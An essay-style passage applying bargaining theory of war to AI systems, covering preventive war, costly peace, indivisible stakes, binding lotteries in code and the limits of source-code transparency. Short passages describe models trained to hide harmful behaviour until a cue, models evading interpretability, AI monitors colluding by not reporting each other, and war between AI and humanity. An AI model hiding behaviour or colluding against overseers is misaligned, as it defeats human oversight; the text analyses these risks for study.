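The threat of attack cannot deter a shift in power that nobody decided on, such as one caused by faster economic growth. Foreseeing such a shift can even cause a war.

In the earlier example where a war now decides both periods, suppose neither side knows whether A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.8, and let *s* be the probability that it falls. If A waits, it can get at most 0.3 in the second period after a fall and at most 0.9 otherwise. The best settlement B could offer is therefore worth 1.9 − 0.6*s* to A, which is more than the 1.5 from attacking as long as *s* is below 2/3.

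If *s* is 1/2, A can accept a settlement and there is no war. But if an inspection tells A in advance whether its chance of winning will fall, A attacks whenever it learns that its chance will fall, so war happens half the time. If *s* is 0.8, A would attack without an inspection. With one, A learns a fifth of the time that it will stay strong, and does not attack. Good forecasts therefore prevent some wars if a side is pessimistic enough to attack without them, but cause some if it would otherwise settle.

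Most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that when states must instead estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the older models predict. AI systems that could read each other well enough to forecast each other's growth would be closer to the states in the older models.

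### Rapid progress in AI

Economic growth usually takes decades to change the balance of power between states. AI developers now release noticeably stronger systems every few months, so advanced AI could produce the large, rapid shifts in power that Powell's condition requires.

Fast progress alone does not satisfy the condition, because if A's and B's systems improve at the same rate, neither side's chance of winning changes. A side that gets ahead also has to turn its lead into military strength. For many weapons this requires factories and trained people, though cyberattacks require little besides the system itself and computers to run it on.

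The most dangerous case is a race in which the winner's lead becomes permanent. The first country to build AI far more capable than people might become so strong that no other country could punish it for breaking earlier agreements. In the example, A's chance of winning in the second period would fall to 0, and the most it could get by waiting would be 1.1. A's leaders might prefer a war now, even if they would gladly accept a share of the wealth from the new AI, because nobody could guarantee them that share.

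It therefore matters whether progress in AI is more like a build-up or growth. Large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide from satellites, so the threat that Debs and Monteiro describe could deter a country from building them. A software improvement may be invisible from outside and can go into use within hours, leaving a rival no time to respond. AI systems that could read each other's code would find such improvements much sooner, but they still could not deter an improvement that took effect before they could respond.

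The threat also causes a large loss when the same technology has peaceful uses. B might want better AI to develop medicines, but A would have the same reason to attack, because it expects the technology to make B stronger whatever B uses it for. If the threat worked, B would give up the medicines as well. Both sides would prefer an agreement that let B develop the technology but bound B not to use its new strength to demand more of the stake.

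B could in principle make that promise in code, but the promise has to outlast the shift in power that makes it necessary. B becomes stronger by replacing its present system with a better one, so a commitment written into the present system is useless unless it also binds the replacement. The owner that builds the replacement therefore has to be bound as well.

B could also share each improvement with A as it arrives, so that the balance never shifts far enough to make an attack worthwhile. This is the AI equivalent of compensation, and it requires less trust because A holds the improvements itself. But sharing a complete system could abruptly reverse the balance if A has much more hardware to run it on.

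### When peace costs more than war

In all these examples, peace costs nothing. Real states pay for armies to deter each other, and Powell notes that most bargaining models leave this expense out. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could keep paying for it.

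Suppose A and B are equally strong and contest a stake worth 1 a year for ten years. To deter an attack, each must spend 0.15 a year on arms. If they split the stake equally, each has 0.35 a year left, or 3.5 over the ten years. A war now would cost each side 1, and the winner would keep the whole stake and never need to arm again. Each side expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from the war, so both prefer it to armed peace. No other division of the stake would make both prefer peace, because armed peace leaves them with 7 in total and war leaves them with 8.

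Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this costly peace and proposes it as an explanation of war in its own right. He attributes the Iraq War to the costs of arming. He also applies the idea to other expenses of peace, such as sanctions and the extraction of tribute. He thinks that sanctions explain the conflicts inside Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and that tribute explains the American War of Independence.

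Some wars therefore leave both sides better off than the peace they would otherwise have had. In the example, an outside power could prevent the war by raising each side's cost of fighting from 1 to 2, but each side would then get 3.5 from armed peace instead of the 4 it had expected from fighting.

If A and B could disarm, the war would still be a costly conflict, because an unarmed peace would give each side 5. They arm because neither can trust the other not to attack a disarmed opponent. Coe traces costly peace to the same commitment and information problems that cause war, and argues that war occurs only when it is the most cost-effective response to them.

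If A and B could each commit to disarming as long as the other did, and each could check that the other had, the reason for the war would disappear. But checking also has a cost. If it costs each side *v* a year, disarmament gives each 10 × (0.5 − *v*), which is better than war only when *v* is below 0.1. If *v* is between 0.1 and 0.15, verified disarmament costs less than arming, but both sides would still prefer to fight.

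Verification by reading code is likely to take few resources, but it would not reveal weapons made in a factory that the code does not control. Disarmament also makes small violations more valuable. Ten hidden missiles change little when each side has a thousand, but they could decide a war when neither side is supposed to have any.

If rearming takes months and the other side can see it start, the threat to rearm may be enough to keep both disarmed. But an AI system that can turn ordinary data centres into weapons by loading different software could rearm in hours. A and B would then have to keep some defences ready all the time, and peace would cost less than before only if those defences were cheaper than the arms they replaced.

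## Stakes that cannot be divided

In the examples so far, A and B could split the stake in any proportion. An indivisible stake cannot be split into shares. One example is a shrine that two religions each insist on controlling alone. Another is an AI system that A and B each want to follow their own orders, when it needs all the available hardware and so only one copy can run. A party's goals can also make a stake indivisible. Land can be divided, but if A's goal requires all of it, a 99% share is worth no more to A than none.

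In the basic example, where A would win with probability 0.6, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so whichever side got nothing would rather fight. If war cost B 0.4 or more, B would expect to gain nothing from fighting and would let A have the stake. An indivisible stake therefore leads to war only if each side's chance of winning is greater than its cost of fighting.

### Fearon's doubts

Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars. Most disputes between states involve several issues and allow many settlements. Even when there are only two possible outcomes, the sides can create others in between.

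One way to settle a dispute over something indivisible is for one side to pay the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In the example, A could take the shrine and pay B something worth between 0.3 and 0.5, which would leave both better off than fighting. The sides could also link the dispute to another one, so that B gives up the shrine and A gives way over fishing rights. They could also take turns or draw lots. Fearon reports that Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

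States often find these remedies difficult or impossible to use. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of letting the two candidates alternate. Alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. The rise of nationalism also made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it had been for seventeenth-century rulers. Fearon concludes that the obstacle is usually domestic politics, not the nature of the issue in dispute. An AI system pursuing its own goals would have no nationalist public to answer to, so it might find these remedies easier to use, unless its goals rule them out.

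### Powell's lottery

Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible stake never eliminates the bargaining range. War over such a stake is already a lottery, with losses from fighting on both sides. If A and B instead draw lots and give A a 0.6 chance, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. Any other draw that gives A a chance between 0.5 and 0.7 is also better than war for both, so they can bargain over the chance of winning the stake instead of dividing it.

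The argument holds however complicated the war is, because each side has some probability of ending up with the stake, and an agreement could give them the same probabilities without the destruction. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which both parties prefer binding arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances are about the same in both.

The argument also applies to risk-seeking sides. If each side values a share at the square of its size, no division satisfies both. But winning the whole stake is still worth 1 and getting nothing is still worth 0, so the same draw has expected values of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two sides, and both prefer it to war.

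The sides have no way to hold each other to the result of the draw. The loser is left with nothing and expects something from fighting (0.5 if it is A, 0.3 if it is B), so it fights whichever side wins, and the draw does not prevent war. Powell concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, and that commitment problems and private information are the only two rationalist causes of war. Fearon's longer list is still in use, for example in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides that present indivisible goods as a separate cause.

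Breaking the agreement is more tempting here than in the treaty example, where it gained a side 0.2. A deposit would have to be worth more than 0.5, half the value of the stake, to make A accept a lost draw.

Payments and turns can require less commitment than a draw. Suppose the shrine earns income each year and A pays B 40% of it. B always has future payments to lose by fighting, so it may keep the peace without a binding promise, as it would under an ordinary division. Taking turns works similarly if the turns are short and holding the shrine doesn't make either side stronger. A draw settles everything at once, so the loser has nothing more to gain from peace. Agents that cannot bind themselves therefore have good reason to try payments or turns first.

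A draw is sometimes self-enforcing. If whoever ran the contested AI system would win a war 95% of the time, the loser of the draw would expect 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 from fighting, and would give up. But this works only once the winner is running the system. If A already has the system when B wins the draw, A would have to hand over what would make B almost unbeatable, and would rather fight first.

### A draw that neither side can rig

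Two agents that can read each other could write the result of a draw into their code, provided that the code binds whoever controls them. They would also need a draw that neither could bias. Kalai and colleagues' method of matching heads and tails gives even odds. For odds of 0.6, A and B could each pick a digit from 0 to 9 and add the two, with A winning if the last digit of the sum is 5 or less. If either side picks at random, all ten last digits are equally likely, so the other side's choice cannot improve its chances.

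A draw that combines a digit from each side works only if neither side knows the other's digit when it chooses, and mutual transparency makes that harder. Programs commonly produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a stored starting value. If B could read A's stored state, it could work out A's digit in advance and pick one that made B win. Each side therefore needs a digit that can't be predicted from its stored state, such as one that a chip generates from physical noise after the other side has read that state. Because one random digit is enough to make the draw fair, each side has to trust only its own chip.

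The sides must also choose at the same time. They can do this over a network by using cryptography. Each side first sends its digit in a sealed form that it can open later but cannot change. The side that opens second might see that it has lost and refuse to open its digit, so both programs would have to treat a refusal as a loss.

A and B must first agree on each side's odds of winning a war. Powell assumes that both put the same probability on each outcome. Suppose instead that A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B thinks its own chance is 0.5. A will not accept a draw that gives it less than a 0.7 chance, and B will not accept less than 0.4, so no draw satisfies both. Inspection can help them reach a shared estimate, but something must still bind the loser to the result.

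### Parties that will not gamble

Powell's comparison assumes that the sides care only about who ends up with the stake and how much the fighting harms them. Scholars of religious and ethnic conflict doubt this. *War on Sacred Grounds* (Hassner 2025) studies disputes such as those over Jerusalem and over Ayodhya, where Hindus and Muslims claim the same site. On his web page, *holy places*, Hassner argues that sacred sites are particularly prone to conflict because they are valuable to both religious and political actors "yet cannot be divided". *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (Toft 2001) similarly argues that talks over homelands fail when an ethnic minority demands sovereignty over the territory it occupies and the state views that territory as indivisible.

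The best argument for this view against Powell is that believers may think gambling a holy site away is worse than losing it in battle, because agreeing to the gamble would itself be a betrayal. Suppose losing the site in a draw is worse than losing it in a war by an amount *k*. If A wins the draw with probability *q*, A expects *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) and B expects (1 − *q*) − *kq*. Together they expect 1 − *k* from the draw and 0.8 from war. If *k* is more than 0.2, their combined loss from fighting, no draw can give both sides at least what they expect from war.

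Binding code does not help in this case because neither side wants the agreement it would enforce. If payments and taking turns are equally offensive, no settlement on offer is better than war for both sides. The war is then not a costly conflict in the sense used here, and Powell's reduction does not cover it. This can happen even if neither side wants to punish the other, which is a separate reason for refusing to settle.

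The evidence on how often *k* is that large is mixed. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, agrees that shrines and sacred objects generally cannot be divided but argues that sacred land often can. People's idea of the land is abstract and may bear little resemblance to the actual territory, so borders can change without dividing the idea. He notes that successive Israeli governments after 1972 proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred its governance to the PLO in 1993 and removed its settlements in 2005. Hassner also analyses compromises that reduced conflict over holy places in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979.

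Sosis also cites research finding that sacred values can outweigh economic incentives, but that symbolic concessions such as apologies can carry great weight. An offer of money may therefore fail where a concession with almost no material value succeeds. An AI system that measured every concession by its material value would miss such settlements.

Goddard, in *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, traces indivisibility to the bargaining itself. Politicians choose how to justify their claims to gain an advantage. Some justifications appeal to certain groups and alienate others, and they can leave each side unable to recognise the other's demands as legitimate. The territory then becomes indivisible without anyone intending it. Goddard contrasts Jerusalem with Northern Ireland, which has seemed to be moving toward permanent peace since 1998 despite continuing incidents.

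Powell finds it interesting to ask why states bargain harder over some issues, but he denies that the answer explains war, because both sides would still do better by drawing lots than by fighting. Toft's answer, which Sosis quotes, is that an indivisibility people have constructed works just like a natural one unless it is easy to undo. The disagreement is partly about different questions, since Goddard explains why the parties may never consider drawing lots, while Powell explains what would stop them from keeping to the result. AI systems that negotiate for governments before a human audience could fail to consider drawing lots even if they were able to commit to the result.

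### Paying a party that wants different things

If a draw is unacceptable, payment may still work, but A must have something B values. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies games in which one player commits to both a way of playing and payments that depend on the outcome. In one of these games, the player gets 0 without commitments, no more than 0 with only one kind, and 1/3 on average with both. The model assumes that the players are risk-neutral and that a payment is worth as much to the receiver as it costs the payer.

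Parties with different goals may not meet that last assumption, but they don't need to. Suppose B gets only *r* for every 1 that A gives up. To give B 0.3, A has to give up 0.3/*r*, and it is willing to give up as much as 0.5. A deal is therefore possible as long as *r* is at least 0.6, which means the transfer can lose up to 40% of its value.

An AI system that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to protect a forest could both use money or computing time. The first could also leave the forest alone, perhaps at little loss to itself. Compensation is impossible only if nothing either side can give up or do matters to the other. The two could still draw lots for the stake then, because that requires only that both want it.

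### Goals that count a part as nothing

The way an AI system's goal is specified can make a divisible stake indivisible. Suppose system A's goal is to hold at least 80% of a territory, and it values anything less at nothing, while system B values every part of the territory equally. If B will concede no more than 70%, no fixed division prevents war.

The agents can improve on drawing lots for the whole territory by letting B keep 20% whatever happens and drawing for the other 80%. If A wins with probability 0.6, it still expects 0.6, because it does not care about the last fifth. B expects 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, instead of 0.4. Both sides prefer this draw to war if A's chance is anywhere between 0.5 and 0.875, a wider range than for a draw for everything. To find this draw, the agents have to know exactly where A's threshold lies, which is a good reason for A to let B read its goal.

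Turning goals into thresholds has drawbacks even when a draw is possible. A party with a threshold may reject a modest payment that would have satisfied it under a graded goal, and it needs an enforceable draw where an ordinary division would otherwise have been stable. Developers could avoid this by giving a system a goal under which each additional share adds some value. With the numbers used here, they would gain nothing by building a system that cannot accept less than everything if its rival would rather fight than give up the whole stake, though they may be tempted to because such a system looks like a tough negotiator.

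Some goals are exclusive by definition. If A and B each want sole control of the most powerful AI system, at most one of them can succeed. The dispute is easier to settle if they want control only for what the system can produce, because they could run it jointly and divide the medicines or the income. If each wants sole control for its own sake, joint control is worth nothing to either, and they are left with a binding lottery or a payment large enough to make one of them give up its claim.

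## Why access to source code may fall short of knowing an agent

Most of the remedies so far assume that an agent can learn how strong another agent is, and what it will do, by reading its code. There are four reasons to doubt this. Some of the facts that decide a war are not in the code. Some programs take about as much computing to predict as to run. Nobody can yet explain most of what a neural network's weights do, even with full access to them. An agent can also change after its code is inspected.

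### Strength that is not in the code

Suppose A reads all of B's code, weights and stored state. B's chance of winning a war still depends on how many computers it can use, how many copies of it are running, what weapons they control and whether an ally would help. B's files would be the same whether it had ten thousand chips or a million.

B's stored state may include records of these things, but only as far as B knows about them. A developer that keeps spare chips for an emergency doesn't have to tell its system, so A could find a record that is wrong even though B believes it. An ally may not have told B what it would do, or may not have decided. Clifton adds that it may be hard to verify that a rival is disclosing its real private information. For example, B could let A read a copy whose memory leaves out a weapon.

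Hidden facts like these lead to war only if they could change the odds of winning enough. In the offer game, A makes an offer that B can only accept or fight over, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Suppose A thinks B is as likely as not to have a hidden reserve. A does better with a low offer, which B will fight over if it has the reserve, only if the reserve would raise B's chance of winning by more than 0.2, the combined cost of the war. If A thinks the chance of a reserve is only one in ten, it does better with the low offer even when the reserve would add just 0.03, and war then breaks out one time in ten.

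A can learn some of this without code, by counting chips or measuring how much power a data centre draws. But these are ordinary arms inspections, and they can show an attacker where to aim.

### Behaviour that is expensive to predict

Even when the code contains everything that matters, a reader may not be able to work out what the program will do. Suppose A has a method that is supposed to predict any program's behavior in at most an hour. B can write a program that runs A's method on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The method must either get this program wrong or take longer than an hour. Mutual transparency makes such a program easier to write, because B can read A's method.

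Duclaux and colleagues give a version of this argument for programs that search for proofs. Their example is a program that searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can never find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false, which their formal system rules out. So the program defects, but no proof of this fits within the length limit, or the program would have found it. A rival that can only search proofs up to the same length therefore cannot predict what the program will do. A rival that can search longer proofs might, though nobody knows in general how much longer the proofs have to be.

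An agent that wants others to believe its promise can avoid the problem by making the promise easy to check. For example, it could put a short, simple program in charge of its weapons and leave the rest of its code complicated. The problem is harder to avoid when A wants to know something that B cannot put into a few lines of code, such as how much damage B would accept before giving in.

Clifton worries that a rival might be able to learn how willing a complex AI civilisation is to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computation, and this worry applies even if the rival has the source code. Suppose A wants to know what B would do in 1,000 possible crises, and B would think about each for a day using all its computers. If A has as much computing power as B and uses all of it, the simulations take nearly three years. A random sample of 100 crises would take 100 days, and would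 usually show how often B fights to within about ten percentage points. That may be enough if both sides would lose a lot in a war. But A also has to simulate what everyone else would do in each crisis, and B may have changed by the time A finishes.

### Weights that people can read but not explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what AI models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

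A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each seem to stand for one concept. This now works on models with billions of weights, but many of the features may not affect the model's behaviour, or may not really exist in the model. Other methods trace which parts of the network produce a particular output. Most explain one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a decision to break a treaty might develop over thousands. The most detailed methods can also need more computing than is practical for the largest models.

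A rival would want to know that an AI system has no hidden plan to break an agreement, which is especially hard to establish. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has some ability or tendency, but cannot show that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues list establishing such an absence among the tasks for which people most need to look inside a model. Yet many of the tools for doing so work on a simplified substitute for the model. Two networks can give the same outputs by different internal methods, so the original may contain deception even if inspectors find no sign of it in the substitute.

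Inspecting a model's internals sometimes reveals behaviour that tests miss. Researchers have trained models to hide a harmful behaviour until a particular cue appears, and ordinary safety tests did not expose it. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the behaviour from the models' internal activity. But a model that knows about such methods may learn to evade them. Barez and colleagues suggest that it could spread a computation over many parts of the network or use circuits that are hard to analyse, so that better inspection would lead models to hide their behaviour more effectively.

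They regard these problems as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. It is less certain that a complete explanation exists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field works from the belief that neural networks have a mechanistic description people can understand. It says the field has found many such mechanisms in large models, but argues that researchers still need to state the field's core assumptions formally.

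Some of these limits may not apply when one AI system reads another. Interpretability researchers generally want explanations that people can follow, and Barez and colleagues note that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. An AI system only needs to predict the other correctly, even if no one can put the reasons into words. But it would still have to deal with incomplete explanations and with a rival trying to hide something.

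A neural network may also understand its own weights no better than its rival does. But war in the offer game requires one side to know something the other does not. If neither side can tell how well B would fight, both can use the same average estimate and settle. Opacity leads to war in this way only if B's side knows more, perhaps because its developer has tested it in private.

Shared ignorance does not help with commitment problems. In the treaty example, where each side gains 0.2 by breaking the agreement, A needs evidence that B will keep it, and A is not reassured if B is also unsure whether it will. B's uncertainty also makes it harder for B to bind itself, since even someone who finds the mechanism behind a behaviour may be unable to control it reliably.

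### Changes after the inspection

An agent can arm in secret or rewrite itself after inspectors leave, but it can also change without intending to deceive anyone. If a system stores what it learns, its memory changes as it works, and its developer may also train it further.

How often A needs to inspect depends on how fast B can change. Suppose B could raise its chance of winning by at most 0.01 a day without A noticing. If war costs each side 0.1 and A thinks B is equally likely to have made the full gain or none, A can tolerate a possible gain of up to 0.2, so it has to inspect at least every 20 days. But if a single training run could raise B's chance by 0.3, A would have to monitor the training itself.

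*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2024) gives reasons to expect sudden jumps in AI capabilities. It cites a 2022 finding by Wei and colleagues that models trained with more computing power suddenly became able to do tasks that smaller models could not. AI systems that help build their successors could make progress even faster. Goldstein also expects disputes about the right to self-improve. He sees no obvious compromise, since any deal that allows some self-improvement also allows some shift in power.

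### Partial transparency and programs that look alike

In the usual program game, each program receives the full text of the other. Duclaux and colleagues replace the text with a belief that assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. The belief depends on the program the opponent actually submitted, but need not identify it. For example, an agent might be able to question a rival without seeing its weights, or might know only which company made it.

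A program in this version of the game first works out which of the possible opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them. It then adds up their probabilities and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. If the total is 70%, a program with a caution of 0.6 cooperates and one with a caution of 0.8 defects. Even the program that cooperates only after finding a proof can now be exploited, because its proofs are about the programs it believes it may be facing, and the real opponent may not be one of them.

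Inspecting source code can be useless in this setting, even when it reveals a good deal. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that leaves the opponent's belief unchanged but takes any action the player likes. When both players have undetectable deviations, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomising are those of the original game, as in the earlier treaty case.

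Suppose the two programs are in equilibrium, and A replaces its program with a lookalike that takes A's best action against whatever B's program is doing. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it does the same thing. If A gained by the swap, the original pair was not an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, then, A's action must already be a best response to B's action, and B's to A's, so the two actions are also an equilibrium of the original game.

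Knowing who built A, how large its network is and how it performed in a thousand tests would not help B if all of these facts could stay the same while A behaved differently once the treaty took effect.

In the treaty example, the agreement fails in every pure-strategy equilibrium if even one side can deviate undetectably. If A can, breaking the agreement is its best action whatever B does. B then gets 0.2 by keeping the agreement and 0.4 by breaking it, so B breaks it too, even if A can read B perfectly. The two sides do no better than if both were opaque.

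The condition is strict because it requires a perfect lookalike, so a program game in which every program produces a different belief does not meet it. But there are far more possible programs than an inspector could tell apart, so real inspections may come closer to meeting it than a small example suggests.

### The experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma to study the range between no transparency and full transparency. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

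Two of the programs ignore their opponent, one always cooperating and the other always defecting. Two search for proofs, one following the rule "defect unless proof of cooperation" and the other "cooperate unless proof of defection". The other four run simulations. One of these does to its opponent whatever the opponent would do to the program that always cooperates. Another cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with both the program that always cooperates and the program that always defects.

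When each program knows exactly which program it faces, the equilibria fall into three groups.

| Equilibria | Example | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Both submit "defect unless proof of cooperation" | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | Both choose at random among three programs, one of which always cooperates | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | Both submit the program that always defects | 0 | 0 |

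The first group also includes mixtures. In one, each player submits an unconditional cooperator with probability 2/3 and "defect unless proof of cooperation" with probability 1/3. A player who switched to always defecting would get 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 2, the same as cooperating. If unconditional cooperators were any more common, defecting would yield more than cooperating. "Defect unless proof of cooperation" is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. In the simulated populations, which all ended in full cooperation, it was also the only program that always survived.

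The researchers then gave the programs less information, in two versions. A program's belief favours either programs that behave like its real opponent or programs whose code looks like the opponent's. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

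| Caution | Belief based on behaviour | Belief based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no information, the opponent is equally likely to be any of the eight programs. A transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely programs, 0.48 about as much as a choice among three, and 0.66 about as much as a choice between two. The more cautious programs need less transparency when it concerns behaviour than when it concerns how the code looks.

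The change at these thresholds is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and a belief based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. Full cooperation becomes possible at 0.48, and all the simulated populations reached it at that level and every higher one, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout.

Below the thresholds there were three narrow exceptions, all with beliefs based on behaviour. With a caution of 0.9 and a transparency between 0.34 and 0.37, for example, the populations cycled among four programs without settling, and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time on average. Slightly higher transparency reduced cooperation, as the populations converged to mutual defection instead, and cooperation did not return until full cooperation became possible at 0.66.

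The pattern also depends on an assumed answer to an open question about the length of proofs. That answer determines how "defect unless proof of cooperation" fares against two of the other programs. If the opposite answer is correct, full cooperation still arises at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. For the more cautious programs, full cooperation is then possible at some low levels of transparency, impossible at some higher ones and possible again above those.

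The choice of programs is another limitation. Duclaux and colleagues tried other libraries of programs only at full transparency. When they added two programs that cooperate with everyone except one particular proof-searching program, a few populations stayed close to full defection. One of the two cooperates even with the program that always defects, but defects against "defect unless proof of cooperation", so it helps the defectors and hurts the program that keeps them in check. The experiments with partial transparency used only the original eight programs, and every player knew what the eight were. A real rival could write a new program designed to look cooperative.

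Duclaux and colleagues see the cooperation in these experiments as a danger. They are concerned with AI systems that people have assigned to monitor each other, where cooperation means that neither reports the other. The transparency that might keep two AI systems from fighting could therefore also help them collude against the people who oversee them.

### Goldstein's case for war, applied to two AI systems

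Goldstein argues that war between humanity and AI systems of roughly human ability is fairly likely, because neither side could judge the odds well. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. The weapons would be new, and biological or chemical ones might not work against machines. Neither side could learn from an earlier war of this kind. Nobody writes an AI system's plans by hand, so people have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. It may also behave unexpectedly in a new situation or act far faster than people can follow.

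As Goldstein recognises, this does not by itself explain war, because both sides might be equally unsure and still settle. If each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, some division satisfies both unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. Goldstein gives three reasons why the estimates might diverge. AI systems and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may be overconfident, because many cannot imagine an AI system as anything but obedient. And bluffing may work unusually well when so little is certain.

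Much of this applies less to two AI systems. They would run on similar hardware, make decisions at similar speeds and be open to the same kinds of attack. Neither would have the human habit of seeing AI systems as obedient tools, unless it had picked that up from human writing. Each could also run a copy of the other through thousands of simulated battles, which people cannot do with a rival government. Bluffing would be harder against a rival that could read the bluffer's plans.

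Even with access to each other's source code, AI systems would have no earlier war to learn from, and it would still be hard to predict how a system behaves in a situation unlike any it has met. Systems built by different developers might also still draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs, so that they think differently and struggle to unite against people. This variety could make war between AI systems more likely, because they would find it harder to predict each other. His other proposals, such as better tests of military ability, more interpretability research and war games, should help prevent war both between AI systems and between AI systems and people.

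Goldstein also expects wars between AI systems and people to be hard to limit. Human armies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a river because each side expected the other to do the same. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose, and AI systems may have no cities or civilians. Two AI systems would be alike in this respect, so each could spare the other's data centres or stored records in return for the same treatment. However, they would have no precedents for where to stop.

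### When a small improvement makes things worse

Clifton argues that complete disclosure and commitment could remove the conflicts that come from private information and broken promises, but that small improvements in disclosure or commitment could make those conflicts worse.

The offer game shows how this can happen with disclosure. Suppose B has a 0.3 chance of winning if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and A thinks B is strong with probability 0.8. This probability is above the threshold of 2/3, so A makes the high offer and there is no war. Now suppose A inspects B and gets a verdict of "weak" or "strong" that is sometimes wrong.

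| Accuracy of the inspection | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| No inspection | 0% |
| 60% | 0% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

An inspection that is right 60% of the time never changes A's offer. Once accuracy passes two-thirds, A trusts a verdict of "weak" enough to make the low offer, and B fights if that verdict is wrong. Further improvements make this rarer, but war remains more likely than with no inspection unless the inspection is perfect.

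A would still want the inspection, because at 80% accuracy A's average payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.432, while B's falls by twice as much. The inexact inspection in the earlier example had a better result because it let A know B's chance of winning to within 0.1, whereas this one is sometimes wrong by 0.4.

In Clifton's example, A can bind itself to attack B unless B pays it 0.3. If A attacks, A loses 0.1 and B loses 0.5. B cannot be sure from A's code that the threat is binding. If B is 50% sure, it expects to lose 0.25 by refusing, which is less than the 0.3 payment, so it refuses. A knows this and makes no threat. If better access to A's code makes B 70% sure, B expects to lose 0.35 by refusing and would rather pay.

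Suppose also that one rival in five refuses on principle, and that A cannot tell which. A now expects 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 from threatening each rival, so it threatens them all and has to attack a fifth of them. Each attack destroys 0.6, and none would have happened if the code had been harder to read.

The increase depends on some rivals refusing and A being unable to tell which ones. If A could read its rivals as well as they can read A, it would threaten only those that would pay and never have to attack. Those rivals would still lose 0.3 each.

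## Incompatible demands between agents that know each other's strength and goals

Suppose A and B know each other's strength, costs and goals perfectly, can bind themselves to any promise, and can split the stake in any proportion. They can still fail to agree on one of the many divisions that both prefer to fighting, as they did in the earlier example after binding themselves to incompatible demands of 0.65 and 0.45.

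In Slantchev's example of a territory worth $10 billion, A expects $4.5 billion from war and B expects $2.5 billion. Peace therefore saves $3 billion, which they can share in any way. Slantchev mentions an even split of the saving, which gives A $6 billion and B $4 billion. But A would prefer to have $7 billion, and B would still rather accept the remaining $3 billion than fight. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, where several outcomes are equilibria and the rules of the game do not determine which one the players will reach. Conditional commitments do not narrow the choice, because by the folk theorem they can sustain any of these divisions.

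### Insist or accept

As in the treaty example, suppose that A and B are equally strong and that each expects a payoff of 0.4 from war over a stake worth 1. Each side can either insist on 0.55 or accept what the other offers. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B insists | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| A accepts | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If A is sure that B will accept, A does better to insist. If A is sure that B will insist, A does better to accept, because accepting gives it 0.45 and insisting gives it 0.4. There are therefore two equilibria, and in each one side insists and the other accepts. Since A and B are in identical positions, neither has a reason to expect to be the one that accepts.

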